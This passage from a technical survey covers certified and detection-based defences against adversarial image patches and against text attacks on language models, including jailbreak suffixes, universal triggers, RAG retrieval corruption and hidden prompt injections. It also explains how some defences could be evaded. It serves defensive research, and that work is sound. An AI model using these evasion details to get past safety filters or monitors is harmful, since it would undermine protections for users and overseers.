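Most tests certify a classifier's answers on clean pictures with known labels. A system in use receives pictures that may already carry a patch, and voting over strips can show which of its answers a patch could not have changed. If "dog" leads by more than 100 votes in the picture as received, no change within one patch-sized area can alter the answer. Undoing the attacker's patch is one such change, so the classifier would also have labelled the clean original "dog". That label could still be wrong if the classifier misjudged the original.

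PatchCleanser's check can't be applied in the same way when the true label is unknown. The defender can only check whether every masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked picture. If a patch has changed the label, the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, so the picture fails the check.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using up to four masks at once and different tests for clean and patched pictures. A certificate for a patched picture has to cover everything that one further patch could do to it, so the result may differ from the original by two patches. The method can hide both patches with two masks and use two more to check that the answer is stable.

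This lowers the certified accuracy on clean pictures to 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser that Zhou and colleagues tested on the same classifier. For 15.6% of clean pictures, MRCert also guarantees that every patched version would receive a certificate. In a test on 500 pictures with real patches of 32 by 32 pixels, MRCert returned the right answer with a certificate for 24.8%, while PatchCURE did so for none. Counting right answers with or without a certificate, PatchCURE did better, with 62.2% compared with 49.0%.

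The table gives ImageNet results for one square patch covering 2% of the image. The classifiers and mask sets differ, so small gaps mean little.

| Defence | Year | What it guarantees | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting, Levine and Feizi | 2020 | Right answer | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchGuard | 2020 | Right answer | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Strip voting with a transformer | 2021 | Right answer | 69.3 | 38.3 |
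| PatchCleanser | 2021 | Right answer | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCURE | 2024 | Right answer | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | 2026 | Right answer, sometimes also certified on patched pictures | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| One-mask agreement | n/a | Alarm | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 2025 | Alarm | 82.5 | 82.0 |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy, 75.5%, with a single round of masks. The masks are arranged so that six of them cover the patch wherever it is placed. If the masked copies get different labels, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does. However, the paper proves only that the masks cover the patch, not that this rule returns the right label.

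An attacker might be able to exploit the rule. Suppose the six copies without the patch are labelled "dog". If the attacker lets one more copy be labelled "dog" and makes all the others "cat", "dog" appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and the majority rule returns "cat". PatchCleanser needs its second round to prevent this kind of manipulation, so it would be wrong to rank 75.5% directly above 62.1%. Lyu and colleagues also cite 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout, an earlier certified defence that is a smaller improvement on PatchCleanser.

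### Size, number and cost

Each of these guarantees assumes a maximum patch size. If the real patch is larger, the proof no longer holds, and Salman and colleagues note that a PatchGuard model has a certified accuracy of zero against patches larger than its mask. Overestimating the size is safe, but certified accuracy falls as the assumed patch grows. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 46.1% against a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% against one of 112 by 112, which covers a quarter of the picture. Even when Xiang and colleagues set up PatchCleanser for four times the real patch area, it certified more pictures than the earlier defences in their comparison.

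The shape of the patch matters less than one might expect, because a few kinds of mask can cover many shapes. Xiang and colleagues show that six rectangles are enough to cover any rectangular patch with at most 1% of the pixels, from long thin strips to squares. Defending against all these shapes instead of only squares reduced certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures from 68.2% to 49.8%.

Defending against several patches is harder than defending against one. With two patches, the defender needs one pair of masks to hide them and another pair to check the answer. With 36 masks, this raises the number of combinations to check from 666 to 66,711. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the picture, compared with 63.2% against a single patch covering 2% of the same pictures. In the MRCert experiments, neither PatchCURE nor strip voting certified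 any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

Even defending against one patch adds considerable computation. PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per picture at its most accurate setting. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Masking in a single round doesn't necessarily reduce the computation, since the CertMask formula requires 1,176 masks against a 2% patch, more than PatchCleanser's 666 pairs.

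Most of this research also assumes that a picture has only one label. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends certificates to photographs with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question that existing defences can handle.

### When a mask hides the object

Masking can guarantee the right answer only if the picture stays recognisable under the masks. A speed limit sign may become unrecognisable, because its meaning depends on a few digits in the middle. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran PatchCleanser on German traffic signs. The classifier they used labelled 99.2% of the signs correctly, but PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with it was 4.8%.

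Saxena and colleagues measured the effect of each mask separately on a smaller network. A mask near the border raised the error rate to about 3%, but each of the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. A certificate requires the network to label the picture correctly under every pair of masks, so these four prevented a certificate for almost every picture, including all 651 speed limit signs in the test.

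Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks. In half the pairs, they took one mask from the middle of the grid so that the classifier trained on more signs with a hidden centre. They left the defence and its certification check unchanged, so the proof still holds. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while the defended classifier's accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

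The new training raised the defence's accuracy on signs with real adversarial patches from 74.6% to 85.7%. Without that training, the defence did slightly worse than no defence (76.6%) because the classifier made so many mistakes on masked signs. These patches targeted the undefended classifier, so a patch designed against the whole system might cause more errors, though not on the certified signs. The results come from 2,000 signs and one training run per classifier.

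Training can't restore digits that a mask has hidden completely, so the classifier must be relying on other clues. The certificate is still valid for that test picture, but those clues might be missing on another road.

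## Certified defences against inserted text

Deleting an inserted block of text restores the original, whereas masking a patch leaves part of the image missing. The simplest certified defence for text therefore needs only one round of deletions. Certificates are harder to obtain when the attacker can scatter tokens through the text or might want to change the model's answer in either direction.

### One erased version is the original

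Erase-and-check, the defence by Kumar and colleagues, screens requests before they reach a chatbot. One of its inventors, Soheil Feizi, had earlier helped to develop voting over image strips. The defence uses a safety filter, which is a classifier that labels a text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the request as received and on versions with up to $d$ tokens erased, and it flags the request if the filter labels any of them harmful. The proof of its guarantee has three steps:

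1. Suppose the filter labels a request $P$ harmful, and an attacker adds a sequence $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens.
2. One of the erased versions leaves out exactly the tokens in $\alpha$, so it is identical to $P$.
3. The filter labels that version harmful, so erase-and-check flags the attacked request.

The proof works for any choice of tokens, so the defender doesn't have to try the $10^{90}$ or so possible contents of a 20-token block. It also shows that certified accuracy on harmful requests is at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, which is easy to measure. Kumar and colleagues measured this ordinary accuracy on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The chat model Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, recognised 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, recognised all 120 of its test requests. When no tokens were erased, a 12-token suffix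 from the GCG attack reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

DistilBERT's perfect score may not hold for other kinds of harmful request, since its training examples came from the same collection as the test requests. The certificate also covers only added text. An attacker who rewords the request starts from a different $P$, which the filter may not recognise as harmful.

As with image defences that raise alarms, the certified accuracy means little without the false alarm rate. Kumar and colleagues tested the defence on safe requests written by ChatGPT, erasing up to 20 tokens from the end. It passed 97% of them with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Each additional version the filter checks can trigger another false alarm. When the defence erased blocks from anywhere in the request, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and they tested it only on blocks of up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still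 passed 98.3% with blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because they had also trained it on partly erased safe requests.

### The cost of scattered tokens

The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. The table gives this number for a request that is 50 tokens long when it arrives, with up to 20 tokens to erase, and the time a filter that handles 1,000 texts a second would take to check them all.

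| Where the attacker may insert | Erased versions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 0.02 seconds |
| In one block anywhere | 810 | 0.8 seconds |
| Anywhere, as scattered tokens | about $10^{14}$ | about 3,600 years |

If the inserted text is a single block of up to 20 tokens, the defence has to try 810 possible blocks in a 50-token request. If the inserted tokens can be scattered, it has to try every set of up to 20 tokens out of the 50. With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per request for blocks of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, they needed 4.6 seconds to cover four tokens and 28 seconds to cover six.

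Checking only some of the erased versions makes the defence faster but removes the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of the versions made by erasing up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt. When an attacker has added a suffix, this sample usually leaves out the exact original request, but the defence still detected more than 90% of requests with GCG suffixes. Erasing part of a suffix must therefore often be enough to break it. An attacker who knew about the random checks could look for a suffix that still works after losing a few tokens.

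The proof also assumes that the added tokens stay separate from the original ones. Kumar and colleagues convert each erased version back into text before the filter reads it, which restores any original token that the insertion split in two. This doesn't help if the tokenizer merges the last letters of the request with the first letters of the suffix, because erasing whole tokens can't separate them. A defender could erase characters instead, but text has several times as many characters as tokens, so the filter would have to check more versions.

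### Why the rule works in only one direction

Flagging a request if any version of it looks harmful suits a safety filter because its attackers, such as someone who wants instructions for making a bomb, only want harmful requests to be labelled safe. As Kumar and colleagues point out, users have little reason to make their own safe requests look harmful. But a stranger who can add text to a document that a chatbot reads might insert a harmful sentence to get the document blocked.

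In sentiment classification, an attacker may want to make a positive review look negative or a negative one look positive. The sentence "the film was not good" could be a genuine negative review or a positive one to which an attacker has added "not". Erasing "not" leaves "the film was good", so a rule that returns "positive" if any version with words erased looks positive would label both reviews positive, which is wrong for the genuine negative one. The rule would also make it easy to disguise a negative review as a positive one, because an attacker could add a few words of praise, and some erased version might keep the praise and lose the criticism.

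Safety filters can make the same mistake. A user might ask, "Is it wrong to explain how to make a bomb?" If the defence erases the first four words, the rest is a request for instructions. Such questions may be rarer among ChatGPT's safe requests than among real users' requests, so the false alarm rate could be higher in practice.

### Deleting tokens at random

If an attacker might want either kind of error, the defence can take a vote over many shortened copies of the text. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each token with probability $p$, classifies what remains, and repeats this many times. The basic version returns the label with the most votes. Let $\mu$ be the share of votes for that label on the clean text.

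Suppose an attacker inserts $n$ tokens, either together or scattered. Each disappears with probability $p$, so all of them disappear from a share $p^n$ of the copies. Those copies look exactly like copies of the clean text, so a share $\mu$ of them get the original label. Even if the attacker controls every other copy, the original label's share is at least

$$p^n \mu$$

With $p = 0.95$, $\mu = 0.95$ and ten inserted tokens, this is $0.95^{10} \times 0.95 \approx 0.57$. The original label still has more than half of the votes, so no other label can win. Twelve inserted tokens leave 0.51 and thirteen leave 0.49, so twelve is the certified radius, the largest number of changes that the certificate covers.

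The theorem by Huang and colleagues is more general. If $x$ is the clean text, $\bar{x}$ is the attacked text, and $D$ is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turn one into the other, the original label's share on the attacked text is at least

$$p^{|\bar{x}| - |x|} \left( \mu - 1 + p^{\frac{1}{2}(D + |x| - |\bar{x}|)} \right)$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in $x$. When the attacker only inserts tokens, $D$ equals the difference in length, and the formula reduces to $p^n\mu$. If the attacker can also delete and replace tokens, then $r$ changes leave a share of at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$. This reduces the radius in the example from twelve to eleven.

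Random deletion can therefore certify a text against scattered insertions, a task that may take erase-and-check thousands of years. It estimates the votes from random copies, so a certificate has a small, known probability of being wrong. The radius is also limited, even if every copy of the clean text gets the right label, because $p^n$ must stay above one half. This allows at most 13 inserted tokens at a deletion rate of 95% and 138 at 99.5%.

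Huang and colleagues tested the defence on malware detection, where the tokens are the bytes of a program file. Attackers can often change bytes in a malicious program without affecting what it does. On one dataset, the median certified radius was 13 bytes at a deletion rate of 95% and 137 bytes at 99.5%. These are almost exactly the limits above, so the deletion rate, rather than the classifier, was the main constraint on the radius. At the 99.5% rate, ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without the defence, and certified accuracy for changes of up to 128 bytes was 91%.

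Malware authors want their programs to look harmless, so Huang and colleagues, like the designers of erase-and-check, could treat the two errors differently. They lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without changing overall accuracy. A radius that large implies a threshold of about 5% of the votes.

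### The cost to short texts

The classifier can still recognise malware after losing 99.5% of a file because the files are long. A radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of a typical file in the test, which suggests that such a file has about 250,000 bytes and that more than 1,000 remain after the deletions. Most reviews and chat messages are far shorter. If the defence keeps 5% of the tokens, a 200-token review is left with about ten on average, while a 20-token sentence is left with one on average and with none in 36% of its copies.

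A single deletion rate can't suit texts of very different lengths. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the rate for longer texts, using

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

Long texts keep about $k$ tokens regardless of length, and short texts lose a fixed share $p_{\min}$ of theirs. If $p_{\min}$ is 90% and $k$ is 20, a 200-token text keeps about 20 tokens, the same as at a fixed deletion rate of 90%. A 1,000-token text also keeps about 20 tokens, instead of the 100 it would keep at the fixed rate, so its deletion rate rises to 98%.

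The proof is more complicated because inserting tokens makes the text longer and so changes the deletion rate itself. Let $\psi$ be the rate for a clean text of $m$ tokens and $\bar\psi$ the rate after the attacker inserts $n$ more. Let $B_i(q)$ be the probability that exactly $i$ of the original tokens survive at rate $q$. Apart from a small rounding term, the bound for insertions is

$$p_y(\bar{x}) \ \ge\ \bar\psi^{\,n} \left( \sum_{i > H} B_i(\bar\psi) + \lambda B_H(\bar\psi) \right)$$

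where $p_y(\bar{x})$ is the original label's share of the votes on the attacked text. $H$ and $\lambda$ are the values for which the expression in brackets equals $\mu$ at the old rate $\psi$. This assumes that the classifier is right only on the copies with the most surviving tokens, which is the worst case because a higher rate makes those copies rarer.

The change in rate has little effect in practice. If an attacker inserts 30 tokens into the 1,000-token text, the rate rises from 98% to 98.06%. With $\mu = 0.95$, the bound is about 0.52, so the answer is safe. At a fixed rate of 90% and the same $\mu$, the bound would be 0.04.

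Huang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of reviews, a set of emails and a set of news articles. The mean certified radius was over 50% larger on average than with earlier methods, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts. The number of altered texts covered by a typical certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-token text, this corresponds to only about four extra inserted tokens, because each one multiplies the number of possible alterations by roughly ten million.

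### Masking a whole trigger

RanMASK, a 2023 defence by Jiehang Zeng and colleagues, replaces random tokens with a mask marker instead of deleting them. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-UTP*, apply the method to universal triggers. They assume that a trigger works if even one of its tokens remains visible. The defence must then mask the whole trigger in more than half of the copies, so for a trigger of $r$ tokens the masking rate $p$ must satisfy

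$$p^r > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.5^{1/r}$$

Random deletion has the same limit when $\mu$ is 1. The table shows how little text remains visible at the required rate.

| Trigger length | Masking rate must exceed | Visible tokens out of 20 | Visible tokens out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.7 | 7 |

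Lou and colleagues measured how masking affects ordinary accuracy on SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews. As the masking rate rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 91% to 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two labels. To recover some of the lost accuracy, they searched for prompts (the instructions that a language model reads along with the review) that worked well on masked reviews. They then combined the predictions from five of these prompts by vote, which gave an accuracy of about 86% at a masking rate of 70%.

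Triggers still often worked at that rate. Those from the search by Wallace and colleagues succeeded on 97% of inputs without a defence, 80% with RanMASK and 51% with the new prompts. These figures come from attacks the researchers ran, so a stronger trigger may exist. Under the formula, 70% masking also guarantees nothing against two-token triggers, because it hides both tokens in only 49% of copies.

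Deletion has another advantage over masking when the attacker inserts tokens, because it removes the trigger completely, while masking leaves a row of markers that was not in the original text. RanMASK's certificate covers replaced words in a text of fixed length, so it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will ignore the extra markers. The rule for the masking rate is therefore a useful guide to how much text must be masked to hide a trigger, but it doesn't certify the classifier against insertion.

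### Certified radii of two and six tokens

Chen and colleagues also certify against replaced tokens, in their case for a language model that detects harmful requests. They mask random tokens or replace them with other random tokens, and average the detector's scores over a million copies. Suppose that the average on the clean request is $p_A$, that the defence masks each token with probability $\beta$, and that the attacker replaces $d$ tokens. The average score on the attacked request is then at least

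$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

because masking hides all the replaced tokens in a share $\beta^d$ of the copies.

With GPT-4o as the detector and random replacement at a rate of 10%, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens. The paper estimates that the harmful meaning is sure to survive only 2.12 replacements on average, so there is little room to increase the radius on such short requests.

These radii depend on a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues label a request harmful if its average score reaches 0.000046, so a top score on about one copy in 22,000 is enough. They chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts, but have no independent estimate of how often it would flag harmless requests from other sources. At a threshold of 0.1, the average radius fell to zero in the settings they tested. The bound for masking explains why, since $\beta^d$ must reach the threshold even if the detector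 gives every clean copy the top score. At a masking rate of 10%, this allows four replacements with the low threshold, but at most one with a threshold of 0.1, and that one only if the detector makes no errors.

The other result, an average radius of 6.41 tokens, comes from a test with Llama-3-8B that imitates a suffix attack. Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, added 20 copies of a padding string at the end, and randomly replaced 25% of the tokens after the first ten. The radius counts the tokens an attacker can replace in that region, so it doesn't cover a six-token suffix added to the text.

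Replacing more tokens gives a larger certified radius, which reached 11.47 tokens at a replacement rate of 50%. At 100%, the radius became unlimited because the detector received none of the original text after the first ten tokens.

### A certificate that depends on the attack

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence by Alexander Robey and colleagues, randomly changes characters in several copies of a request, gives each copy to the chatbot and follows the majority of the results. Its original certificate relies on the assumption that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed, so it does not cover suffixes that survive such changes.

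Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two chat models with 7 billion parameters. The attack success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the curve they fitted for $k$ random character changes was

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

They therefore assume only that a suffix fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. Suppose a request has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and the defence changes $M$ characters chosen at random. Let $X$ be the number of changed characters that fall in the suffix. A single copy then defeats the attack with a probability of at least

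$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X \ge k], \quad \text{where} \quad \Pr[X = i] = \frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{m-M}{m_S-i}}{\binom{m}{m_S}}$$

In the paper's example, a 240-character request has a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters. With $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives about 93% for a single copy. A majority vote over ten copies easily exceeds the 95% target.

This certificate is more realistic than the original, but it still depends on assumptions about the attack. The value of $\varepsilon$ comes from experiments with known attacks, and the analysis assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the defence's random changes. An attacker who searched for suffixes that survive those changes could make $\varepsilon$ much larger. The proof for erase-and-check, by contrast, makes no assumption about how the suffix works.

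### Voting over windows of text

Levine and Feizi got much better certificates against image patches from strips than from scattered pixels, because a patch overlaps few of the strips. The same should hold for a trigger that forms one unbroken block of text, but inserting it shifts the text that follows, which is a problem when the divisions are fixed. Huang and colleagues describe a malware defence by Saha and others that pads or trims each file to a fixed length where necessary and aggregates predictions on fixed-size chunks. A single byte inserted near the start of the file changes every later chunk.

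Overlapping windows solve this. Suppose a classifier votes on every run of $s$ consecutive tokens, and an attacker inserts one block of $r$ tokens. A window that lies entirely before or after the block keeps its content, even if it has moved. The insertion breaks up at most $s-1$ of the original windows and creates at most $r+s-1$ new ones. In the worst case, the winning label $c$ loses all the broken windows and the runner-up $c'$ gains all the new ones, so the answer is safe if

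$$n_c > n_{c'} + r + 2s - 2$$

where $n_c$ and $n_{c'}$ are the numbers of votes on the clean text. Take a 200-token review, windows of ten tokens and a ten-token trigger. There are 191 windows, and the winning label needs a lead of more than 28 votes. With two labels, 110 votes are enough, or 58% of the total. Random deletion that keeps the same number of tokens on average would need about 84%.

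The guarantee for windows covers only a single block, whereas the one for random deletion also covers scattered tokens. Many ten-token windows may also contain no opinion of the film, so it isn't clear that the right label would get 58% of the votes. Ten random words from the whole review might be more informative, although consecutive words preserve phrases such as "not good".

SmoothLLM appears to be less effective when it changes consecutive characters than when it changes scattered ones. In the curves that Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted for Llama 2, the attack success rate is about 10% after ten consecutive changes, compared with 2% after ten scattered changes. Scattered changes probably work better because they damage more of the suffix's tokens. This is consistent with the result for image strips, because SmoothLLM is meant to damage the attack in every copy, while strip voting is meant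 to keep some views free of it.

### Separate answers from separate documents

Some texts already come in separate pieces. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. An attacker who publishes a malicious web page may get it into the search results but can't edit the other pages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this separation in a defence called RobustRAG. Two of its inventors, Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal, had also worked on PatchCleanser.

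RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, generates an answer from each group separately, and combines the answers, so one malicious passage can affect only one group's answer. For multiple-choice questions with one passage per group, a simple vote is enough to combine the answers. With ten passages, a malicious one displaces the lowest-ranked passage and leaves nine others. If the leading answer among those nine is ahead by more than one vote, the attacker can't change the result.

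Free-text answers are harder to count because a program that compares strings would treat "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" as three different answers, even though all three correctly answer the same question. Asking a language model to merge the answers is risky because a malicious answer could contain instructions that affect how the model merges them.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from each answer, count how many answers contain each keyword, and discard keywords whose count is below a threshold. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages or the separate answers.

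Suppose the threshold is three and one passage is malicious. Among the nine answers from honest passages, "Everest" appears seven times, "Nepal" twice and "Fuji" never. The attacker can't remove "Everest" or raise "Fuji" above one, but can decide whether "Nepal" reaches the threshold. The keywords are therefore either "Everest" alone or "Everest" and "Nepal". The defender runs the model on both sets and certifies the answer if both results are correct. With more borderline keywords, the defender has to try every combination of them, and Xiang and colleagues give up when there are more than 15.

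Keywords lose too much information in longer answers such as biographies, so RobustRAG has a second method that builds the answer one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when given each group of passages. Each group can add at most 1 to a token's total, which limits the attacker's influence. If the leading token isn't far enough ahead, the system uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

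On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 38%. An ordinary RAG system answered 69% correctly and had no certificates. In tests, RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%. The evaluation mostly assumes one malicious passage among ten. If malicious passages outnumber the useful honest ones, even a person relying on the same passages couldn't find the right answer reliably. Separating the passages may also lower accuracy on questions that require facts from several of them. Putting more passages in each group helps, but leaves fewer independent answers to count.

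RobustRAG must run the language model many times for each question. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid this by combining the passages before the model answers. They form every subset of $n$ passages from the $K$ retrieved and represent each subset as a vector. They then look for the smallest ball centred on one of these vectors that contains more than half of them. The subset at the centre supplies the information for the answer.

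This works only if most subsets are free of malicious passages. If two of ten passages are malicious, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, which is a majority. Only 56 of the 120 possible triples are clean, so subsets of three would be too large.

The certificate limits how far an attacker can move the centre. Let $R$ be a radius large enough that a ball around the original centre still contains more than half of the subsets after any allowed attack. The ball around the new centre also contains more than half of them and has a radius of at most $R$. The two balls must therefore share at least one subset, so their centres are at most $2R$ apart. For the faster approximation that Tan and colleagues use in practice, the limit is three times the estimated radius.

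In one test, with 20% of the retrieved passages malicious, PRA-RAG answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded on 1%. The certificate limits the change in the vector that represents the passages, but a small change could still lead the language model to give a different answer, so the certificate doesn't guarantee either figure.

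## Detecting patches and detecting inserted text

A certificate covers only the attacks within its threat model, and computing one can take hundreds of runs of the model. Many defences offer no proof and instead look for signs of tampering, so that the system can reject the input or remove the suspicious part. Image and text detectors look for similar signs: content that is improbable in itself, doesn't match its surroundings, or has an unusually strong influence on the model's answer.

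### Noise in images and gibberish in text

Early patches often looked like coloured noise, in which neighbouring pixels have very different values. Local gradient smoothing, a 2019 defence by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues, darkens pixels where the values change sharply. Jedi, a 2023 defence by Bilel Tarchoun and colleagues, slides a window over the picture and computes the entropy of the pixels inside it. If a share $p(v)$ of the pixels have the value $v$, the entropy is

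$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Four identical pixels have an entropy of 0 bits, and four that all differ have 2 bits. Jedi marks the windows with unusually high entropy, uses a neural network to complete the outline of the patch, and fills in the area. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), who describe a rival defence in *PAD*, point out that Jedi's thresholds depend on the typical entropy of clean pictures and of patches. So the defender needs to know something about both in advance.

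Early suffixes against chatbots were gibberish, and perplexity filters exploit this. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, and a text's perplexity is the exponential of its average surprise. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed detecting attacks by their perplexity. That year, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested such a filter with five chat models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so every request passed without a suffix. With GCG suffixes added, at most 1% passed on any model. A version that checked the text in windows of ten tokens stopped all the requests with suffixes.

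Pixel entropy depends only on the pixels in a window, so computing it doesn't require a model. Next-token entropy, which some text detectors use, has the same formula but measures how unsure a language model is about the next token. Surprise depends on which token actually comes next. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each. The next-token entropy is 0.24 bits, but if one of the three unlikely tokens comes next, its surprise is 6.6 bits. If all four tokens have a probability of 25%, both the entropy and the surprise are 2 bits. A fluent suffix can therefore avoid surprising tokens and still leave the model unusually uncertain.

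### Patches that don't match the scene

A patch usually comes from a different source than the rest of the picture, and PAD looks for two signs of this. The first is low mutual information between neighbouring windows $A$ and $B$:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

This is how much knowing the pixels of $B$ reduces the uncertainty about those of $A$. One part of a brick wall is a good guide to the part beside it but a poor guide to a sticker on the wall. The other sign is a difference in image quality. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail, and a pasted patch may have lost a different amount than the picture around it. PAD compresses the picture again and measures how much each pixel changes, which can reveal the difference.

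PAD combines the two maps, keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the picture and removes small isolated spots. It matches what remains with object outlines from a general-purpose segmentation model and fills the matching areas with black. It needs no example patches for training. The compression clue is weaker for printed patches because a camera records the patch and the scene together, but PAD still reduced the attack success rate to 2.27% on photographs from APRICOT, a collection of real scenes with printed patches.

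Researchers disagree about whether patches have low or high mutual information. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually high values in patch regions and uses them to find patches. PAD's published formulas also give higher scores to windows with more mutual information, although the formulas are based on the argument that patches have less.

The way mutual information is estimated may explain this. If two unrelated windows each have four pixels, and no value repeats within a window, then each value in one window is paired with exactly one value in the other. The estimate is therefore 2 bits, as if one window determined the other. Noisy regions can score high just because their pixels vary, in which case the detector is partly measuring pixel entropy again.

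Text detectors have less need for a separate measure of mismatch because a language model already predicts each token from the text before it. Jain and colleagues note that perplexity rises when a passage doesn't follow logically from the preceding text, even if it is grammatical.

### Parts of the input with too much influence

Even an attack that looks inconspicuous has to influence the model to work. Digital watermarking, a 2018 defence by Jamie Hayes, looks for dense clusters of pixels with large loss gradients and masks them. This lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 12%, perhaps because the object that determines the correct label can also have large gradients.

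Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square over a picture and classify the picture at each position. They then average the entropy of the classifier's label probabilities across positions. Entropy here measures the classifier's uncertainty about the label. Attacked pictures had a higher average than clean ones, because covering part of the picture often disrupted the attack. On CIFAR-10, with nine standard attacks, the detector was right more than 62% of the time in most cases and 96.5% at best.

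Attacks such as PGD, one of the nine, make faint changes to a whole picture and compute them separately for each picture. The result may not apply to patches. A classifier could stay confident in "toaster" unless the dark square covers the patch, so the average uncertainty might remain low.

For text, a detector can use the attention weights that a model computes anyway. Rennervate, a defence described by Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, looks for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. It works as follows:

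1. The chatbot starts its answer, and the defence records how much attention up to 32 tokens of the answer give to each token of the document, in every layer.
2. A small network uses these weights to score each document token as part of a hidden instruction or as ordinary text.
3. The defence averages the scores over five neighbouring tokens, which removes isolated errors.
4. If more than five tokens in a row still look like an instruction, it flags the document. It can then delete the suspicious tokens and run the chatbot again.

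Zhong and colleagues trained the detector separately for five language models and tested it on 5,000 clean documents and 5,000 with hidden instructions. It raised false alarms on 0.5% to 2.4% of the clean documents and missed 0.3% to 1.8% of the attacks. Prompt-Guard, a classifier that reads only the text, flagged 70% of the clean documents.

The detector was less reliable on tasks outside its training data. On five new combinations of tasks, its accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 100%. In the worst case, it missed 35.3% of the attacks on LLaMA3. In those attacks, the user had asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, and the hidden instruction was to give a sentiment label instead.

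### Patches that look natural and suffixes that read well

If a detector looks for noise, an attacker can use a patch that resembles an ordinary picture. Jing and colleagues compared several defences on photographs of people, using programs that find and outline each person. The table gives the mean average precision of one such program, Faster R-CNN, with a noise patch of 100 by 100 pixels and with six natural-looking patches. Faster R-CNN scored 96.1 without a patch or a defence. The SAC defence uses a network trained to recognise noise patches.

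| Defence | What it looks for | Noise patch | Natural-looking patches, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 3.8 | 65.2 |
| Local gradient smoothing | Sharp changes | 96.1 | 70.4 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 94.2 | 67.5 |
| SAC | Patches like those in training | 96.2 | 66.4 |
| PAD | Mismatch with surroundings | 96.3 | 83.5 |

All four defences almost completely undid the effect of the noise patch, but only PAD helped much against the natural-looking ones. The natural-looking patches were also weaker even without a defence, so making a patch look natural may reduce its effect. PAD's inventors ran the comparison and had to adjust Jedi's thresholds for some patches, so another team might get better results from Jedi. PAD located only 31% of the copies of one natural-looking patch, compared with 67% to 81% for the other five.

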